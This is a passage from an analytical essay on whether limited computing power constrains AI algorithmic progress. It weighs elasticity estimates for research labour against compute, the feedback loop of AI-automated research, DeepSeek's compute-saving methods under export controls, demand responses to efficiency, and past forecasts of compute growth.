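| AdamW optimiser | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

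The experiments in the transformer paper took about one fifteen-thousandth of the compute later used to train Chinchilla. They ran on eight chips with a combined speed less than a tenth that of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most innovations of this kind make an existing calculation more efficient without changing its result, so researchers can check them with a few training steps, though this may take many chips.

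Barnett then worked out which innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on compute. A cap on total FLOP at the level used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers could have designed smaller experiments or run their chips for longer.

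But the data also leave out a lot of compute. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett didn't count earlier research or later studies that tested an idea at larger scale. He had no access to methods that companies keep secret, and he left out everything after pretraining. His count also gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that would have stayed within the caps might account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The transformer would have stayed within both caps, but Chinchilla's training run, which confirmed a better split between model size and data, would have far exceeded the cap on FLOP.

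The count also doesn't measure how an algorithm's benefit can depend on the size of the model. Researchers limited to eight chips could have invented the transformer, but they couldn't have trained the large models that benefit most from it.

Among innovations that required a non-negligible amount of compute, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.86 to 3.38). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and capping compute at that level could start to slow progress. But the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, so the typical published experiment became smaller relative to them. This is some evidence that experiments don't have to grow in proportion to the models that benefit from them.

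### When more researchers can't make up for less compute

Economists use a production function to describe how well one input can replace another. The debate about AI research usually relies on this one:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

K is research compute, L is research labour (by people or AI systems), and Y is how fast algorithms improve. The constant a is the weight on compute, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

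Suppose a is 0.5 and compute stays at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). One unit of labour gives a speed of 1, a hundred units give 1.98, and the speed can never exceed 2 however much labour is added. If the elasticity is 2, then r is 0.5 and the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5√L)². A hundred units of labour then give a speed of about 30, and the speed has no upper limit.

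| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, only more compute can raise the limit, and doubling compute doubles the limit. Forethought reports that estimates from other parts of the economy, converted to elasticities, range from about 0.45 to 0.87. One well-known estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make algorithms improve only about five times as fast as they do now.

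Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automation could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight human researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

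Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought answers that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of such experiments that the world can run must therefore have fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

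That is a good reply to the claim that progress needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. It is a weaker reply to the claim that there is a milder bottleneck, because growth in the number of researchers over the same decade may have hidden its effect.

Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The two ends of the elasticity range would be hard to tell apart at first. Ten times the labour would make research 2.8 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast at 1. But adding more labour could never make research more than 32 times as fast at 0.83, while at 1 there is no limit. A company could therefore speed up a lot, and METR could find no bottleneck for the coming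 year, even if compute would eventually stop the acceleration.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. If the two inputs have to be used together, the ratio should hardly change. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function implies:

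ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/p) + a constant

Here w is the wage, p is the price of compute and s is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated s from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of compute as the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using at the time.

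In a second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute.

| Data used | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

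The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The first version supports almost the opposite conclusion. The price of a unit of compute fell far relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without them.

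The weakest part of the data is research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The exact ratio doesn't affect the estimates if it stayed constant, but they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed.

The assumption also causes a problem in the second regression, which controls for training compute. Because research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute, almost the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit follows automatically from the assumption, and the estimated elasticity depends only on how staff numbers changed.

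The raw-compute result is also somewhat uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively similar in every test, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1 and would imply a distant limit on progress, at about 300 times the current speed. In an online comment, Whitfill agrees that the elasticity might also change over time. If it fell below 1, rapid progress could continue for a while and then fizzle out.

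More recent papers leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. It adds that nobody knows whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in training and experiment compute to future research.

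Better data would have to come from the companies. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the existing estimates inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors. They suggest randomly varying both staff and compute between teams. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

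### Whether progress could sustain itself on fixed compute

Cunningham and colleagues also approached the problem from another direction. More capable AI speeds up research, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms make AI more capable. They asked whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It is strong enough if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

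- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The response of research to capability is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. They found almost no direct evidence for this number.

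The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point makes research 15% more productive, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. That efficiency gain is worth roughly one more point.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI provided no measurable speed-up when the earlier model came out in February 2025. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect each extra point to add more than the last, so the average could understate the current benefit.

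The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The same survey would then suggest that progress can already sustain itself. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies need to measure than for deciding whether AI progress still needs more compute.

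Companies are using more compute to do the work of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The returns may diminish quickly. In a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers paid off for longer. However, the agents' result comes from a single run.

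### Algorithms that need more compute to pay off

The feedback calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). Because of the evidence that many improvements depend on scale, Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 10 and A is 5, capability is 50. Raising A to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the developer doesn't have the compute to use those algorithms. If T then rises to 20, capability rises to 400. Under this formula, automated researchers could find much better algorithms, and capability still wouldn't rise until someone built more data centres.

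Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works exactly like this. They point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than anyone could get, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The past dominance of scale-dependent methods is therefore only weak evidence about what researchers could achieve on fixed compute.

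### How much scale dependence distorts measured progress

When methods depend on scale, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress, inflating estimates of the return to research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this objection but argues that the distortion is probably small.

The size of the error depends on how a company measures progress. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It can compare the two years' algorithms in two ways:

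- It can take the 2026 model as it is and calculate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is about 3.3.
- It can train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then calculate what the 2025 algorithms would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

The second method is right for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. Davidson guesses that companies use the first, but the results are fairly close because compute only tripled between the two models. Older innovations don't distort the comparison much, since both years' algorithms already include them. The distortion would be much larger in a comparison with methods from ten years earlier.

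Davidson's reasoning about frequent comparisons is sound, but his numbers are invented, so they can't show how large the remaining error is. On a logarithmic scale, the second method gives about three-quarters as much progress as the first. A correction of that size would raise the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation from 15% to about 20%. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, tripling the compute increased the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about half, a larger increase than in Davidson's example. Most of the other changes they tested depended much less on scale. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to make the correction properly.

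Even a corrected figure would reflect years in which experiment budgets were growing. The second method compares algorithms at the same training compute, but researchers found the 2026 algorithms with whatever experiment compute they had by then. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Predicting progress on fixed hardware would also require knowing how many of those algorithms researchers would have found if experiment budgets had stayed the same.

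## Developers with fewer chips, and how demand responds to better methods

US export controls have created a rough test of how far better methods alone can take a developer. No frontier developer has run that test directly by freezing its hardware. The controls prevent Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China (Sultan and Baptista, 2026, *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices*), so Chinese developers have had to work with fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals. Under the leadership reading, they should stay behind even if their methods are excellent.

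The experiment is imperfect because Chinese developers can get some foreign chips and learn from American models, and because scarcity gives them an unusually strong reason to look for ways to use less computing power. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it performs roughly as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about eight times as many chips, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

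Most of the FLOP savings came from the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary transformer, each layer passes every token through one large network. Most of V3's layers instead contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores 256 experts and runs only the eight with the highest scores (*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025). A shared expert also processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters.

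Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves other chips idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that counts only when the router chooses which experts to run. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

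The 6ND rule, with active parameters and V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 5.6 times as much as Chinchilla and less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is plausible for an H800. The reported hours are therefore consistent with the size of the model and its training data.

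DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and which chips can process faster. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the precautions against rounding error. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at their original precision. The software scaled numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value couldn't make the rest less accurate, and regularly moved running totals into 32-bit storage. Low precision reduces the money and chip time spent on each FLOP but not the number of FLOP, so it doesn't change the 6ND figure.

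### What the reported cost left out

In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's later training stages are far too few to include the reinforcement learning behind R1.

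Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's share was similar, the compute needed to develop it cost about $25 million to $58 million. That would still be cheap by American standards, but it is roughly four to ten times the widely quoted cost of its final training run.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the lag behind the leaders

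DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation of models in April 2026, in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter and token counts needed for the same calculation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

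V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, yet its base model outperforms that of V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. DeepSeek's methods or data must therefore have improved. The two V4 models also provide a rough test of the fixed-methods reading, since they share a design but differ in compute by a factor of about four. V4-Pro scores higher on factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step agentic tasks, while V4-Flash comes close to it on reasoning problems if allowed to generate longer reasoning.

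DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It therefore estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months. That lag is plausible, since V4 came out about four months after GPT-5.2, but the benchmarks may overstate the model's ability. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4-Pro only approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5. Qu reports in *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that the company also admitted it lagged behind Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. On public tests of agents, V4-Pro was about level with two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, so the result doesn't depend on one exceptional team.

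The lag hasn't obviously grown. V3 matched models released earlier in 2024, so it was probably also some months behind. V4 came out 16 months after V3, according to the release dates in DeepSeek (2026). DeepSeek's pretraining compute tripled between the two models, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year, while the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year.

The leaders may not have used much larger training runs than DeepSeek for the models it was trying to match, which could explain why the gap in capability didn't follow the gap between the largest runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less, so V4-Pro may have had more than a tenth of the training compute of some of its closest rivals. Followers can close a gap of that size quickly. Even at 16-fold a year, the low end of the catch-up rates estimated from released models, the compute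 needed to match a result falls by a factor of four in six months.

DeepSeek's later releases continued the pattern. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash in September. The model uses 16 billion active parameters when writing, a third as many as V4-Pro, and 8 billion when reading. DeepSeek claims that the new model beats V4-Pro and credits new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement came from more compute in a later stage of training. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, finds that early outside tests give more support to the claim that the model is good value than to the claim that it leads in intelligence. An October update brought the model closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*. So the Chinese developers have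 followed closely without taking a lasting lead, as the leadership reading predicts.

### Distillation and access to chips

Some of DeepSeek's progress may have come from its rivals' compute. TechRadar's *Nvidia out?* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic later made a similar allegation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* estimates that distillation can effectively multiply a smaller company's compute severalfold. It also cites guesses that leading developers spend about 20% of their compute on generating data. A rival that trains on a leader's outputs gets some of the benefit of that compute while paying only for its queries.

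The accusers compete with these companies, and nobody outside them knows how much distillation took place. Distillation also can't explain everything, since training on another model's answers doesn't teach a developer how to balance experts or multiply 8-bit numbers, and those techniques cut costs whatever the training data. But if distillation supplied much of the capability, DeepSeek's results overstate how far better methods can replace compute, because its models would have been worse without the larger models that others trained.

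The other confounder is that the export controls let Nvidia chips through. DeepSeek bought the H800 legally, chips were also sold on the black market, and TechRadar repeats an unconfirmed rumour that the company used up to 50,000 Nvidia chips for R1. The rumour is compatible with the figure of 2,048 chips, which covers only V3's final run. With 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could have repeated V3's pretraining in a little over two days, leaving plenty of capacity for experiments. That would still be far less computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s.

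Chinese chips have since become a partial substitute. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* reports that V4 runs on Huawei's chips, while disagreements between the two governments held up sales of Nvidia's H200. By December 2026, V4.1-Flash was serving many users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. But Huawei can't make enough of these chips, because other export controls restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were rushing to secure supplies.

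When DeepSeek launched V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Sultan and Baptista report. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered more chips. Pro has only about four times as many active parameters as Flash, so much of the price difference probably reflected scarcity, and perhaps the memory needed to store the larger model. DeepSeek still had to ration its best model, so better methods had not replaced most of its need for compute.

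### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

The DeepSeek case fits a general argument that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance p that a developer can reach as a function of its investment in training compute:

p = f(i)

Here i is the investment in dollars, and f combines the price of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms. When either improves, f rises, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance.

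Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. A company with $10 million can now build what used to take $100 million, but a company with $100 million can build what used to take $1 billion. The smaller company can now match the larger one's previous model, but it is still behind. If a new ability appears only above some level of performance, the company with the larger budget gets it first.

Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which the leader's advantage shrinks, such as a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra efficiency since then has mostly helped others catch up. Diminishing returns have a similar but milder effect. Under the re-fit Chinchilla formula, training runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP have reducible losses of about 0.14 and 0.09. If a new method makes both runs ten times as efficient, the losses fall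 to about 0.09 and 0.06. The leader still has ten times the compute, but its advantage in loss shrinks from about 0.05 to 0.03.

Whether a smaller gap in loss matters depends on the use. In trading or litigation, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal. Small differences in reliability can also become large ones over long tasks.

Their basic model assumes that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time and that budgets stay constant. They relax both assumptions, and both changes favour the leaders, who have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret. Methods that save more compute at larger scale would help the leaders further. DeepSeek's openness also helps its American rivals, who can read about its methods and adopt them on more chips, while DeepSeek can't read about theirs. People who train no models benefit from that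 openness too, because anyone with suitable hardware can run V4.1-Flash, whatever it cost DeepSeek to train.

### When a saving increases total use

The total-use reading is about all of these developers and their customers together. Suppose a better method cuts the compute needed for a given piece of work by a factor of g, and lower prices then raise the amount of work people want by a factor of g^e. The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number. Total compute changes by:

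g^e / g = g^(e−1)

Take a tenfold saving, so g is 10.

| Elasticity e | Work done | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | Rises about threefold |

If e is above 1, greater efficiency raises total use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal.

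The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving and that nothing else affects demand, but neither is quite true for AI. Improvements that make old work cheaper often make new work possible too, and people may want that new work even if the price per token doesn't fall.

### Sparse attention as a current saving

Sparse attention is a recent way to save computation that developers have already put into products. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The 6ND rule leaves out this work, which makes up most of the computation when a model works through a large body of code or a long chain of reasoning.

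DeepSeek's version, introduced in 2025, adds a small component called an indexer, which quickly scores every earlier token so that the model can apply full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. Verdict reports that this let DeepSeek roughly halve its prices, and DeepSeek says the loss of quality was small. V4 also compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries. DeepSeek claims that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for stored context. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. These savings are in addition to those from sparse attention, which V3.2 already used.

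Outside researchers have confirmed parts of the design, but not those percentages. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes experiments on the released V4-Flash model. In 21 of its attention layers, the indexer picks at most 512 entries for each new token. Another 20 layers read a version of the context compressed 128 to 1, which would turn a million tokens into about 7,800 entries. The researchers counted how many positions the indexer scans, not how many the model then reads.

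That difference limits the saving. If reading one earlier position costs a and scoring one costs s, each new token costs roughly:

sn + ak

Ordinary attention reads every earlier position in the text. Sparse attention reads only a selection, but its indexer still has to score all of them to choose which to read. If scoring a position takes a twentieth as much computation as reading it, sparse attention always needs more than a twentieth of the computation of ordinary attention, however long the text. Compression reduces the number of positions to score but doesn't remove the problem.

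Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, claims that its model uses a selection step whose total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Verdict reports that the data firm Appen tested the model and found near-perfect retrieval from texts of 6 and 12 million tokens, along with coding scores near the frontier. Those tests don't show how computation grows with length, so the main claim remains unverified. A former OpenAI researcher suspected that the model was adapted from an existing open one, and the company later conceded that it had not trained the model from scratch.

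DeepSeek expects people to use the compute it saves for more work. The V4 report presents reducing the compute needed for long contexts as a way to make longer tasks and more reasoning at inference feasible. If a user who used to give V3.2 100,000 tokens now gives V4-Pro a million, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as V3.2 would at that length, but processing ten times as many tokens still takes at least 2.7 times the compute. The actual increase would be larger, because V3.2 needed less compute per token on the shorter text.

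### Prices and spending

The usual evidence that AI is getting more efficient is falling prices, such as those Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues recorded. DeepSeek's 2026 prices show why price is a poor measure of compute over shorter periods.

| Month | Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April | V4-Pro at launch | $3.48 |
| May | V4-Pro after a 75% cut | $0.87 |
| August | V4-Pro at peak hours | 27 yuan, or about $3.90 |
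| September | V4.1-Flash | $0.60 off-peak, $1.20 at peak hours |

The compute needed to run V4-Pro can't have fallen by three-quarters in a month and then more than quadrupled. The May price extended a temporary promotion. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) describes the plan to double prices at busy times as a way to manage limited resources, much as electricity companies do. Sina's *AI大模型DeepSeek为何突然涨价350%？* (2026) attributes the August rise to the cost of computing power, a push to make money and confidence in the product. If DeepSeek's claims for V4.1-Flash are right, the price of performance at V4-Pro's level or better still fell by a factor of about three to six from April to September.

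Rationing after a price cut is consistent with demand that is very responsive to price. But DeepSeek also released a better version of V4-Pro in August, which would have attracted users even without the price cut, and nobody can separate the two effects without usage figures.

More efficient methods haven't reduced the industry's total use of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The hourly price of renting a GPU still rose about 30% in 2026, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts more than 10 in 2027. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,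 had built for itself.

It is tempting to calculate the elasticity from these figures. If the compute needed for a given piece of work fell tenfold in a year while total compute tripled, e would be about 1.5. But this credits the whole increase in demand to lower prices. Let h be the factor by which demand would have grown anyway, because models became more capable and more people learned to use them. Total compute then changes by:

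h × g^(e−1)

With g at 10 and a threefold rise in the total, an h of 1 gives an elasticity of 1.5, while an h of 9.5 gives 0.5. Growth as large as the second case assumes is plausible, given that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. The threefold rise is therefore consistent with better methods having tripled the use of compute, but also with their having cut it to a third of what it would otherwise have been. It rules out only the prediction that efficiency gains would outweigh everything else and leave data centres idle.

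### Spending as a sign of belief and competition

A sceptic could accept these figures but deny that they show a technical need, since companies may buy chips because they believe in scaling or fear what their rivals will do with them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an industry in which everyone feels they are in a race. It counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge model. In its mid-2026 assessment, three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) were not succeeding despite the money they spent.

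Google, Meta and xAI are weaker counterexamples to the leadership reading than they seem. Google and Meta own more chips than OpenAI rents, but they also use them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI isn't sure that Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and thinks Meta's AI laboratory probably had less. xAI had less than half of OpenAI's total compute. Still, xAI handed over a data centre that, according to Second Thoughts, it couldn't use, so something other than chips must have been holding it back.

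The sceptical argument applies best to research and training. When the reward goes to whoever is slightly ahead, each company has a reason to outspend the others even if the extra compute improves its models only a little. Together, they could then spend far more than the technology requires, and their budgets alone would not show whether rivalry or technical need was driving the spending.

Belief in scaling is a less convincing explanation for the demand for computing power when that power is used for inference. A developer that serves more customers has to run more calculations, whatever it believes about scaling. Paying customers are using so much of the capacity that the rise in GPU rental prices and the queue for Huawei's chips are hard to explain by belief alone.

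DeepSeek is a useful test of the sceptic's view, because it had shown that it could build strong models cheaply. In April 2026 it was seeking at least $300 million from outside investors. By August it was expanding its computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Bloomberg's *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that by November it had raised about 100 billion yuan, or more than $14 billion. Its research budget may reflect competition with other developers as much as need. But it also lacked capacity to serve V4-Pro, a practical problem that more efficient models had not solved.

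## Forecasts, supply limits and methods not yet proven

Researchers have predicted that a compute shortage like DeepSeek's could spread to every developer if chips, electricity or money ran out. They have also predicted that such a shortage could stop mattering if someone found a method that needed far less compute.

### The 2022 forecast of a slowdown

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser published *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They started from OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, and gave three reasons why this couldn't last:

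- Training would cost too much. At Google's cloud prices, a run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the entire US gross domestic product (GDP) by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date moved only to May 2027.
- There weren't enough chips. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By the end of 2025, a single run on the trend line would need every one of the world's data-centre chips for three years.
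- Large models are hard to spread across many chips. One model of 2021 used 4,480 GPUs, with each copy split over 280 of them, and passing results between chips can take a lot of time at that scale.

The trend broke, as predicted. Had it continued until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 900 times Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training compute.

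Their view of what would come next has held up less well. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Growth in compute has slowed a great deal from a 3.4-month doubling time but remains very fast, with the largest known training run growing about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

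The three obstacles also proved less limiting than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend about $13 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, on one model. No known training run has cost that much, but according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute of all kinds by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. Lohn and Musser had used the Apollo programme, at 2.2% of GDP, as an example of an enormous national effort. Spreading work across chips was another of the obstacles, but xAI built a cluster of over 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3.

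### Power, chips, data and latency to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
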